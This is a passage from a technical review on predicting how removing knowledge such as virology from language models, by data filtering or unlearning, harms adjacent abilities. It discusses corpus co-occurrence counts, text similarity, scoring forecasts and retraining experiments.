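# Predicting the side effects of removing knowledge from AI models using training data statistics

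## What is being predicted, and from what information

AI developers sometimes want to remove certain knowledge from a language model because they fear someone will use it to make a weapon, or because they face a copyright dispute or a request to delete personal data. The removal can also damage harmless abilities. For example, a model that loses its knowledge of virology may get worse at answering questions about vaccines or the immune system. Researchers have therefore asked whether they can predict this damage before they remove anything. The predictions that need the least computation would use statistics of the training data, such as how often a word occurs, how often two terms appear together, and how similar two bodies of text are.

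A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how it learns to do this. During training, the model predicts each token in a very large collection of text, the corpus, from the tokens before it. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the average loss. The model learns facts in the process. For example, to predict the end of a sentence naming the author of "A Room of One's Own", it has to learn that the author is Virginia Woolf.

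Training does not sort knowledge by subject. Training on an article about influenza adjusts the same parameters as training on one about cricket, and the model learns something not only about viral proteins but also about antibodies, how scientists report trials, and English grammar. Side effects arise from this mixing. Anyone who has the corpus can count how many of its sentences about antibodies appear in articles about viruses, and such counts can help forecast the side effects.

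### Filtering, unlearning and the model that never saw the data

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows general biology and medicine but no virology. The virology texts, and the knowledge in them, are the forget set. Everything the model should still know is the retain set. Adjacent knowledge is the part of the retain set closest in subject to the forget set, such as immunology, epidemiology and cell biology. Tax law is also in the retain set, but few people would expect removing virology to harm the model's knowledge of it.

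Filtering means removing virology from the corpus before training the model. The developer can filter out whole documents or smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried both in a similar case, removing medicine and checking for damage to the related subject of biology. Their token-level version keeps the document in the corpus, but training ignores the loss on the flagged tokens and, in one variant, also replaces them with a placeholder. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used virology as one of four removable subjects, alongside a core of web text, code and general scientific papers. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) targeted knowledge related to biological threats.

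Unlearning changes a finished model's parameters to remove chosen knowledge. Theorists judge it against the retraining counterfactual, which is the model that the same training would have produced without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state this formally. If D is the training data and F is the forget set, unlearning succeeds when it produces a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. They complain that the word "unlearning" now covers many methods that do not have this aim, such as training a model to refuse questions. Common usage has nevertheless settled on the broader meaning, which is any change to a trained model intended to remove knowledge from it.

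Collateral loss is a drop in a harmless ability caused by removing something else. For filtering, it is the gap between two training runs. With L(j) for a model's loss on some harmless subject j, say immunology:

collateral loss from filtering = L(j) after training without F − L(j) after training on all of D

For unlearning the same gap is only one part of the total:

collateral loss from unlearning = [L(j) retrained − L(j) original] + [L(j) unlearned − L(j) retrained]

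The first bracket is the filtering gap again, and it depends on the data and the training recipe. The second is any effect of the unlearning algorithm on immunology that retraining would not have had. Gradient ascent, for instance, runs training in reverse on the forget set to raise the loss there. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of forget-set answers by treating them as rejected answers, and another family of methods scrambles the model's internal activations on the targeted subject. Yoon and colleagues point out that none of these guarantees a match with retraining. The second bracket can be large. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose on average 3.8-fold on passages that merely shared a subject with the forget set. Under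 NPO and a third method, the average rise stayed within 1.65-fold even on the forget set. A forecast based only on the texts would have to be the same for all three algorithms.

The forecast target depends on which data the counterfactual removes and what, if anything, replaces it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples from removing the whole concept they represent. If the developer lists 500 virology papers and the corpus holds 50,000, a model retrained without the 500 will still know virology, and its knowledge of immunology will hardly change. Retraining without all 50,000 would cause a different collateral loss. Replacing the removed papers with more general biology may improve adjacent knowledge, while training on less text gives no such compensation. These are all valid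 counterfactuals, but a forecast made for one should not be scored against another.

### Four levels of information

A forecaster can draw on more or less information, and the differences in cost are steep.

| Information | Example in the virology case | Needs the model, or one like it, in trained form? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text alone | Share of all mentions of "antibody" that disappear with the forget set | No |
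| Text plus embeddings from a separate model | Distance in meaning between the virology texts and the immunology texts | No |
| Gradients of the trained model | Overlap between the parameter changes that virology and immunology texts call for | Yes |
| Results of calibration runs | Measured damage after removing bacteriology, used to predict the damage from removing virology | Yes, and the removal must actually run |

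Only raw text, alone or with embeddings, yields data statistics in the strict sense. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Su and colleagues computed theirs with a small public model that turns each passage into 384 numbers. An embedding model adds outside knowledge of what words mean, which simple counting lacks, but it contains no information about the model the developer intends to alter.

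Gradients do contain that information, since they show which way each parameter would have to move to lower the loss on a given text. The best-known method built on them, the influence function, estimates how the loss would change if a training example were removed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that this calculation takes place at the final parameters of a trained model. Unlearning starts from a trained model, so it meets this requirement. A developer filtering data, however, wants to decide what to remove before paying for training, and could obtain gradients only by first training some model, probably a small one, on the unfiltered corpus.

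A calibration run is a removal carried out and measured so that a predictor can be fitted to the result. It may remove a different subject from the same model, or the same subject from a model that takes less compute to train. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different training sets and checked whether the sets that gave a small model a low loss also gave a large model a low loss. Results for models of 57 million and 760 million parameters generally agreed closely, although the smaller model used 175 times less compute. With 370 times less compute, the agreement weakened on two of six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, both made up of questions and answers. These results are encouraging for calibration, but they come from comparing entirely different training sets, such as one drawn from Wikipedia and another from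 elsewhere. Removing a single subject can be a much smaller change. In the main experiment of Roland and colleagues, virology came to roughly 40 million tokens beside a core of 16 billion, or a quarter of one percent, and so slight a change may not affect a small model in the same way as a large one.

Some predictors combine these levels. The predictor of Su and colleagues takes only texts and embeddings as input, but they fitted it to the measured results of earlier unlearning runs. Those runs take a lot of compute, but once the predictor is fitted, a forecast for a new forget set takes little.

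### Measuring the damage

Loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, is the most direct measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, or equivalently the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the text, adjusted for length. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Adding 0.1 to the loss therefore multiplies perplexity by about 1.1. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently. This matters much more when comparing studies than when comparing a model with its own filtered or unlearned version.

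Benchmark accuracy is closer to what users notice. MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, has separate categories for virology, anatomy and clinical knowledge, so it can show damage to one subject and not another. But accuracy reveals little when a model scores near chance. A model that is guessing among four options scores about 25 percent both before and after the removal. Rathi and Radford found their smaller models too weak for benchmarks to show whether filtering had an effect, so they used loss for those models instead.

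A forecast of damage has to specify the measure, because different measures can show different amounts of damage. Su and colleagues turned passages into quiz questions and tested the Llama model on them after gradient ascent. On subjects far from the forget set, perplexity had risen 2.3-fold, but accuracy had fallen by only about three percentage points.

Raw loss has a further defect when the aim is to compare subjects. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly at the end, so a gap of 0.05 may represent a few hours of training on one subject and weeks on another. Roland and colleagues deal with this by converting loss into compute. The compute ratio is the share of a baseline model's training compute at which the baseline reached the same loss as the model under test. They obtain it as follows:

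1. While training the baseline on all the data, they record its loss on each subject about a hundred times.
2. They fit a smooth curve to those points, of the form loss = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted for that subject.
3. They read the curve backwards, to find the step at which the baseline had the loss that the filtered model ends with.
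4. They divide that step by the one the curve gives for the baseline's own final loss.

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and the filtered model's final loss on immunology equals the baseline's at step 7,000. The compute ratio is then 0.7, meaning the filtered model is as good at immunology as the baseline was 70 percent of the way through training. A ratio of 1 means no damage, and ratios above 1 are possible. Rathi and Radford report the inverse of this kind of ratio, as a slowdown. Their 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine corresponds to a compute ratio of about 0.00014.

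Any such figure is an average over the text it is measured on, so it can hide a loss in one subject. In the experiments of Roland and colleagues, data filtering left the core at a compute ratio of 0.99, but that ratio averages over web pages, code and scientific papers. A serious loss confined to immunology would barely change it.

Small side effects also have to be distinguished from random variation. Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the texts are random. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens gave final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a gap of 0.02 between one filtered and one unfiltered model of that kind might be due to chance. Benchmark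 scores are often noisier. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last thirty saved versions of a single training run. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models of 1.3 billion parameters differed greatly in benchmark accuracy even when only their starting parameters varied.

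Heineman and colleagues recommend perplexity-type measures over accuracy for this reason, while *Physics of Language Models* warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to capability. Both can be right, because perplexity detects slight damage better than accuracy does but is weaker evidence that the damage matters in practice.

### Scoring the forecast

Most studies score a forecast by Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the outcomes. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. In the following invented example, a forecaster ranks five harmless subjects by how much accuracy the model will lose on each when virology is removed. The developer then removes virology and measures each drop in percentage points.

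| Subject | Predicted rank | Observed rank | Predicted drop | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Epidemiology | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cell biology | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Pharmacology | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ecology | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With n subjects and no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subject's two ranks. Two subjects have swapped ranks, so Σd² is 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This is high, but with only five subjects a random ordering would do at least as well one time in 24.

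The rank correlation of 0.9 also doesn't measure the size of the losses. It would still be 0.9 if every observed drop were a hundred times smaller. The developer would probably call off the removal if immunology lost 12 points, but nobody could detect a loss of 0.12.

R squared takes size into account. It is 1 minus the forecast's total squared error divided by the total squared error from predicting the observed average for every subject. In the table these totals are 69 and 73.2, so R squared is about 0.06. The forecast got the order nearly right, but it underestimated the worst losses by half and did only slightly better than predicting the average for every subject.

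Any serious method should beat two trivial forecasts, one that predicts equal damage everywhere and one that predicts no damage. Which is harder to beat depends on the case. With the drops in the table, predicting no damage gives an R squared of about −3, far worse than the forecaster. With drops a hundred times smaller, predicting no damage is off by less than a tenth of a point on average, while the forecaster is off by three and a half points. The equal-damage forecast has an unfair advantage when it uses the observed average, which nobody knows beforehand. A fair version would take the average from earlier removals, so it too would need calibration runs.

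The table ranks subjects for a single removal. A developer choosing among several possible forget sets instead needs a ranking of removals by their effect on a single subject, and success at one kind of ranking does not imply success at the other. Research on attribution mostly uses a version of the second kind. Its standard test, the linear datamodeling score, fixes one test example, retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, and computes the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the randomness of retraining adds an irreducible error to this score. Forecasts of filtering have the same limit, because even a forecaster who knew the exact average effect of removing virology could not predict exactly how any single retrained model would turn out.

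## Correlations between corpus counts and what models know

The simplest training data statistic is a count of how often the text supports a fact. Researchers have found, in models whose training data is public, that language models answer questions about frequently mentioned facts more accurately. If this relationship also holds when text is missing, such counts could predict the damage from a removal. However, most of the evidence is observational, because researchers counted facts in a corpus and tested models trained on all of it.

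### How to count a fact

Researchers usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). They can't list every possible wording of the relation, so they count the passages that mention both Dante and Florence and assume that many of them state the relation. The count depends on how they recognise a mention and how long a passage they allow.

String matching searches for a name as written. It is fast, but it can confuse things that share a name and miss mentions that use a different one. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Buffalo", which may be a city, an animal or an American football team that writers also call "the Bills". They searched Wikipedia for 1,000 entities (particular people, places, organisations or things) and had a language model judge whether the passages they found mentioned the right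 entity. When they searched for the standard name with matching capitals, the share of correct passages fell to 84 percent as the search returned more results. When they ignored capitals and added every known alias, it fell to 27 percent.

Entity linking uses the surrounding words to match each mention to an entry in a database such as Wikidata. Gottesman and colleagues combined it with Wikipedia's own hyperlinks and with coreference resolution, which works out what "the team" or "he" refers to. At least 97 percent of the passages found this way were correct, even in long lists of results. Other corpora lack such reliable hyperlinks, and linking programs do badly on obscure names. In *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025), one of the best tools found only about 15 percent of the little-known entities. Counts are therefore least reliable for rare facts,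 where missing a few documents also makes the largest proportional difference.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted whole documents. This method picks up facts spread over several sentences, but also long pages that mention Dante and Florence for unrelated reasons. They read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, 27 percent contained something relevant, and 40 percent contained nothing relevant. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted single sentences instead. Coincidences are less likely within a sentence, but this method misses "He was born in Florence" if Dante's name is in the sentence before. A count of 1,000 therefore means different things in the two studies, and a forecaster cannot apply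 a curve from one to counts made with the other's method.

A corpus of hundreds of gigabytes is too large to reread for every question, so researchers first build an index that lists, for each word or entity, the documents containing it. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to link the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. They could then count the documents that mention a pair of entities by comparing two lists. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) indexed the words of 97 million educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching pages, searched those for the answer, and asked a language model whether the surrounding text answered the question. String matching alone found support for 73.9 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and the language model check cut this to 66.2 percent.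 The labels seem reliable, since a model trained on these pages correctly answered only 0.8 percent of the questions marked as unsupported. But the method cannot count beyond 100 documents, so it suits rare facts better than common ones.

### Counts and accuracy

In the best-known study, Kandpal and colleagues tested models of up to 176 billion parameters on two question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The largest model, BLOOM, correctly answered 25 percent of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data and more than 55 percent of those that had about 10,000. That is a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

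Counts of a single name predicted accuracy less well. They correlated with accuracy overall, because famous people and places appear alongside many other things, but the correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. In the virology case, a forecaster should therefore count documents that mention both "antibody" and "B cell", for instance, rather than all mentions of "antibody".

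Kandpal and colleagues also ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora. The rankings were similar, with rank correlations between corpora ranging from 0.87 to 0.97. Someone without access to a developer's corpus could thus estimate which facts are common in it, but not which documents a filter would remove.

Later studies found the same pattern in smaller models. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia alone. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together than with the count of either one or the number of visits to the relevant Wikipedia pages. In models of about two billion parameters, Gu and colleagues found that accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty supporting pages as on questions with one to five. They found no such rise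 in a model of 561 million parameters, but it answered fewer than 2 percent of the questions correctly, so its accuracy could vary little with frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same relationship across many languages and from early in training.

Christoph and colleagues trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and gave them a multiple-choice test. On facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences the models scored between 26 and 33 percent, and on more frequent facts between 79 and 89 percent. The researchers then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer, where x is the number of matching sentences and α is a constant for each model, between 0.084 and 0.120:

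P(correct) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

Even with no matching sentences, the curve gives 12 percent. Some of this must be lucky guessing. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their simple matching missed some sentences, or that the models made educated guesses from related facts. If the models guessed this way, co-occurrence counts will not predict some of the collateral loss. A model may work out an immunology fact from virology papers that never state it, and removing those papers would then damage its knowledge of that fact even though the fact's count had not changed.

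The two Wikipedia studies differ on which facts larger models know better. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on rarer facts. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped mainly with facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages. This may be because the models in the second study had to produce the answer, whereas a multiple-choice test can detect a weak preference for the right one. Either way, a forecaster cannot assume that a slope measured on a small model will hold for a large one.

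*Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) tried to forecast recall using only information available before training. The researchers trained models of 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters, added a public model of 1.1 billion, and tested all four on 12,468 facts. When they grouped facts with similar counts, the logarithm of the co-occurrence count predicted each group's accuracy with an R squared of 0.68 to 0.75. They then took account of how often each term appears without the other. They argue that models recall the location of Nvidia's headquarters more easily than that of Apple's, even at equal co-occurrence, because "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. Their measure is based on mutual information:

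I(s,o) = P(s,o) × log[P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

P(s) is the share of paragraphs that mention the subject, P(o) is the share that mention the object, and P(s,o) is the share that mention both. Adding this measure and a correction for model size raised R squared to between 0.84 and 0.86.

Forecasts based on corpus counts were much worse for individual facts than for averages over a whole subject such as immunology. The mean squared error for individual facts was about 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of around 22 percentage points.

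Oddly, the formula also predicts that a model will learn the connection between "antibody" and "B cell" slightly better if a filter deletes virology papers that mention "antibody" but not "B cell". After the deletion, a larger share of the mentions of "antibody" occur alongside "B cell". A plain count of documents that mention both terms would predict no change. The study tested only models trained on complete corpora, so it doesn't show which prediction is right.

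### Text similarity

Counting works for facts with names in them, but for broader abilities a forecaster might instead measure how closely a test resembles the training text. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) examines the common belief that models do better on tasks that resemble their training data. It uses six measures, based on word frequencies, embeddings and perplexity, to compare two large corpora with the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tests.

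No measure correlated significantly with accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between accuracy on a task and the similarity of its questions to their closest training documents was 0.08. Within a task, the questions the model got right were no closer to the training text than those it got wrong. The similarity measures were also inconsistent with one another.

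Accuracy did correlate with similarity when the task stayed the same. Yauney and colleagues had a model decide whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, then translated the posts from English into other languages. The translations were less similar to the mostly English training data, and accuracy fell. When the model had to decide instead whether a post was made before or after noon, the similarity was almost unchanged, but the model did no better than chance.

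The negative result suggests that ranking subjects by their similarity to the training data does not reliably show which ones a model is good at. It is weaker evidence about whether similarity can forecast the damage from removing a subject. A removal changes the training text but not the test, so it is more like the translation experiment, in which similarity did track performance. But translating a test into another language is a far more drastic change than removing one subject from a corpus, and Yauney and colleagues did not retrain any models. They also acknowledge that their benchmarks may all have been too similar to the training data for the differences to matter.

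### From a count to a forecast

*Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models with public training data, suggests counting how often a piece of information occurs in order to predict whether a model of a given size will recall it. The same idea gives a forecast of damage. If accuracy rises by b percentage points for each tenfold increase in supporting documents, and a filter removes r of a fact's n documents, then:

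predicted change in accuracy = b × log₁₀((n − r)/n)

Suppose a fact about antibodies has 2,000 supporting documents, and accuracy on such facts rises by 8 points with each tenfold increase in documents, slightly less than in BLOOM. A virology filter removes 1,400 of the documents, leaving 30%. The base-10 logarithm of 0.3 is about −0.52, so the forecast is a drop in accuracy of about 4.2 points. If the filter removed only 100 documents, the forecast drop would be about 0.2 points, which would be very hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. For a whole subject, the forecaster repeats the calculation for many facts and averages the results.

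This formula depends only on the share of documents removed, so a fact that loses 14 of its 20 documents gets the same forecast as one that loses 1,400 of 2,000. The formula also gives no usable forecast when a filter removes all of a fact's documents, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The curve from Christoph and colleagues avoids this problem. The table shows the results of both for the invented fact. It uses α = 0.120, the highest value they found, and treats their sentence counts as document counts.

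| Documents removed | Documents left | Drop from the 8-point rule | Drop from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,400 | 600 | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,900 | 100 | 10.4 points | 15 points |
| 2,000 | 0 | undefined | 53 points |

In both forecasts, a model can lose a large share of the documents that support a fact with little loss of accuracy, and most of the drop comes when the last few are removed. The fitted curve is rough, though. At 1,024 matching sentences, it predicts about 62 percent accuracy for the model with this α, which scored 85 percent on facts with at least that many. Because the curve underestimates accuracy on common facts, it will also underestimate how far accuracy can fall when a filter removes those facts completely.

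### Whether the assumptions hold

The forecast assumes that models answer some questions more accurately because the training data contains more relevant documents. But questions about rare facts might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Because the annotators were given the background text, this shows only that the questions are not harder to understand. The facts could still be harder to learn for some reason other than their rarity.

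Their retraining experiment is more direct evidence. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then sorted TriviaQA questions into ranges by document count, picked 100 from each range, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. This removed about 30 percent of C4. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and barely at all on those with few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway.

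This suggests that the link is causal, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore reported only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but this does not separate the effect of losing those documents from the general decline. A comparison with equally common facts whose documents stayed in the corpus would have separated the two and also measured collateral loss. They also deleted every supporting document for each fact, so the experiment tests the fall to zero, not the fall from 2,000 documents to 600.

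The forecast also treats all matching documents as equally useful. If only 33 percent of them contain the answer, as in the sample that Kandpal and colleagues read, then about 660 of the 2,000 documents in the example support the fact. The 1,400 that the filter removes might include all 660, and the model could then lose the fact. If they include as few as 60, the 8-point rule would predict a drop of only 0.3 points. A filter selects documents by subject, so there is no reason to expect it to remove useful and useless ones in equal proportion. In later retraining experiments, reported in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) also found that the usual ways of matching documents to facts do not fully explain what models can do.

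Even documents that state the same fact may differ in how much they help a model learn it. Gottesman and colleagues looked at whether passages named both the subject and the answer or referred to one of them indirectly, as in "the 47th president". Among facts with more than ten shared passages, the ones the model got right had a somewhat higher share of explicit mentions, and the gap was widest for the most frequent facts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests giving more weight to documents that name the subject and answer explicitly.

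The forecast also depends on the curve keeping its shape after filtering. The curve comes from comparing different facts within one corpus, but it is used to predict how accuracy on a single fact changes between the original corpus and the filtered one. Some evidence that the shape holds comes from Christoph and colleagues, who tested their models throughout training and counted only the sentences seen so far. Accuracy at a given low count settled fairly early, so a model trained on half of Wikipedia did about as well on facts that had appeared ten times in its training data as a model trained on all of it.

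But training on half of Wikipedia is like removing text at random, whereas a virology filter removes related texts together. The filter may take away neighbouring facts that a model uses to make educated guesses, and so lower its accuracy even on facts whose counts stay the same. Timing also matters. Gottesman and colleagues found that, between saved versions, their largest model forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in that stretch of training and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. Unlearning algorithms also have their own effects, which this curve does not cover, although a fact's frequency may influence how hard it is to unlearn.

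Finally, the forecast depends on having something to count in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond factual questions, and one of their experiments suggests a limit. When they gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy no longer rose with the number of relevant documents and instead fell slightly. Models can find an answer in a given text whether the fact is rare or common, so counts for individual facts do not measure how much the corpus supports this ability. Arithmetic is a partial exception, since Yauney and colleagues cite earlier work in which models solved problems more often when the numbers in them were common in the training data.

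Much of the immunology a developer would want to protect combines recall with reasoning. To explain why a live vaccine is risky for a patient with a weak immune system, a model has to draw a conclusion from several facts. A forecaster can count the documents behind each fact by searching for a pair of names, but no such search identifies the documents from which the model learned to combine the facts.

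## Retraining experiments that take facts out of the data

The correlations between counts and accuracy come from comparing different facts, which may differ in more than their counts. For example, a model trained on little text about France might still answer "Paris" when asked for the country's capital, because Paris is a famous capital. A developer planning a filter needs to compare accuracy on the same fact with and without its documents in the corpus. Researchers can make this comparison by changing the text, retraining the model and keeping everything else the same.

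Keeping everything else the same is hard because deleting documents also shortens training, as it did for Kandpal and colleagues. *LoRIF* (2026), which tests attribution methods by removing the documents they rank highest, notes the same problem.

### Rewriting a short stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing documents instead of deleting them. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data, the order in which the model read it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Anyone can restart from a checkpoint and repeat the next stretch of training with some of the documents changed. Nadkarni and colleagues did this for models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five steps:

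1. They chose facts that the model learned during the stretch, from a set called ParaRel that contains facts such as (Greece, capital, Athens). A fact qualified if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, then right at the end of the stretch and at later checkpoints up to a fixed point. Each stretch yielded between 62 and 367 such facts.
2. They searched the stretch for documents that mention both the subject and the object of a chosen fact.
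3. They replaced each of these with an unrelated document from the next stretch. More than 96 percent of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the original.
4. They restarted from the checkpoint at the beginning of the stretch and trained on the altered text with the same settings.
5. They compared the result with a model retrained on the unaltered text.

Replacing the co-occurrence documents, 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents in a stretch, lowered accuracy on the chosen facts. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer for a relation. Nadkarni and colleagues then replaced every document that mentioned the subject or the object. This affected 17.3 to 43.7 percent of the documents and stopped the model from learning the facts at all.

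Documents that mention only one of the two names therefore seem to help a model learn a fact. Some may state the fact outright, using a name that the search missed, and others may narrow down the possible answers. Nadkarni and colleagues left earlier stretches of the data unaltered, and these probably helped too. They were not enough by themselves, since the model was still getting these facts wrong when the altered stretch began.

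When Nadkarni and colleagues instead moved co-occurrence documents forward from the next stretch, the model learned many but not all of the facts early. They also replaced co-occurrence documents with ones that express the same relation between other entities, such as another country and its capital. Accuracy fell about as much as with unrelated replacements, so documents about other capitals did not make up for losing the ones about Athens.

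The method also works for associations other than facts. The models tended to match pronouns to professions according to gender stereotypes, and this bias shrank when Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents mentioning those professions. The swap changed less than 1 percent of the tokens.

### Questions without a pair of names

Many exam questions contain no pair of names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents by their similarity to the question and its correct answer, and replaced the top 1,000 for each question. They used two ranking methods, BM25 and Dense Passage Retriever (DPR). BM25, a standard search formula, scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. DPR compares embeddings. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions the model had learned during the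 stretch.

| Question set | 1B model, BM25 | 1B model, DPR | 7B model, BM25 | 7B model, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −13.8 | −3.8 | −38.0 | −27.7 |
| OpenBookQA | −18.5 | −10.7 | −12.7 | −8.0 |
| SciQ | −41.5 | −30.4 | −30.0 | −25.6 |

Accuracy again stayed well above the majority baseline. On MMLU, for example, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 46.8 percent, while the baseline was 26.9 percent.

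These results are more encouraging for text similarity than those of Yauney and colleagues, who found that similarity did not indicate which tasks a model is good at. Similarity may be a poor way to rank different tasks but still identify documents that matter for a particular question. BM25 did better than embeddings in all six comparisons, but the comparisons were uneven because BM25 selected longer documents and so replaced more text each time. For MMLU at 7B, BM25 replaced 16 percent of the tokens, compared with 9.7 percent for DPR.

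Many of the replaced documents did not contain the answer. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate samples of the matched documents. By its ratings, 10 to 61 percent contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and the search method. A much larger share was on a related topic. Removing the documents matched to a question therefore also removes a lot of related text, which could harm the model's other knowledge.

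### What the control group can hide

Nadkarni and colleagues checked for such harm by also testing the models on all the ParaRel facts they had not targeted. Average accuracy on these facts barely changed, even with more than 40 percent of the documents replaced, so the drop on the targeted facts was not part of a general decline.

The control group's average is weaker evidence that related facts were unharmed, because the group contains roughly 9,000 facts. If the chance of a correct answer fell by 30 percentage points for each of 100 close neighbours of the targeted facts, the average would fall by only about a third of a point. The group also includes facts the model had not yet learned and so could not lose. A better test would group the untargeted facts by closeness, for example into those that share a subject with a targeted fact, those that share only an object, and those that share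 neither.

Averages have also hidden local damage in work on unlearning. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) used unlearning to remove the digit 9 from a model that recognises handwritten digits. Compared with a model retrained without any 9s, the unlearned model lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most similarly to 9. Because the baseline was a retrained model, this damage came from the unlearning algorithm and does not show that retraining harms similar digits.

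Random variation limits the precision of these experiments. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training from the same checkpoint, with identical documents in the same order, they got a different model each time. They attribute this to how the work was divided among processors. The 7B model had originally answered all 77 of its targeted MMLU questions correctly, because only questions it got right were chosen. Over three repeats with unchanged text, it averaged 84.8 percent on those questions, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. A drop of 38 points is far outside this range, but with so few questions, a collateral loss of one or two points would be undetectable.

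The experiments also covered very little of the models' training. The altered stretches were 500 steps long for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B model, all within the first few thousand steps, when the models were learning most of these facts. If removing documents early only delays when a model learns a fact, that fact would count as lost here, although a fully trained model might know it. The same method can be applied to longer or later stretches. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes repeating an entire late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, 50 billion tokens long, with only the planned substitutions differing from the official run. That study is about detecting whether a model has trained on a document, but researchers could use the same design to measure the effect of a filter.

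### Removing facts from Persian text

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can use facts learned in English to answer questions in Persian. It includes a random-removal control, which shows what happens to the targeted facts when a similar amount of unrelated text is removed instead. This differs from the control group of Nadkarni and colleagues, which shows how a removal affects other facts.

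They took an English model with 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some English to limit forgetting. They then repeated this training with different versions of the Persian text and tested each model on 500 facts. For each fact, the model had to pick the right answer from five options. The wrong options were deliberately chosen to be plausible. For example, a question about a country's capital included other large cities in that country.

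| Persian training text | Share of tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without sentences that name the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
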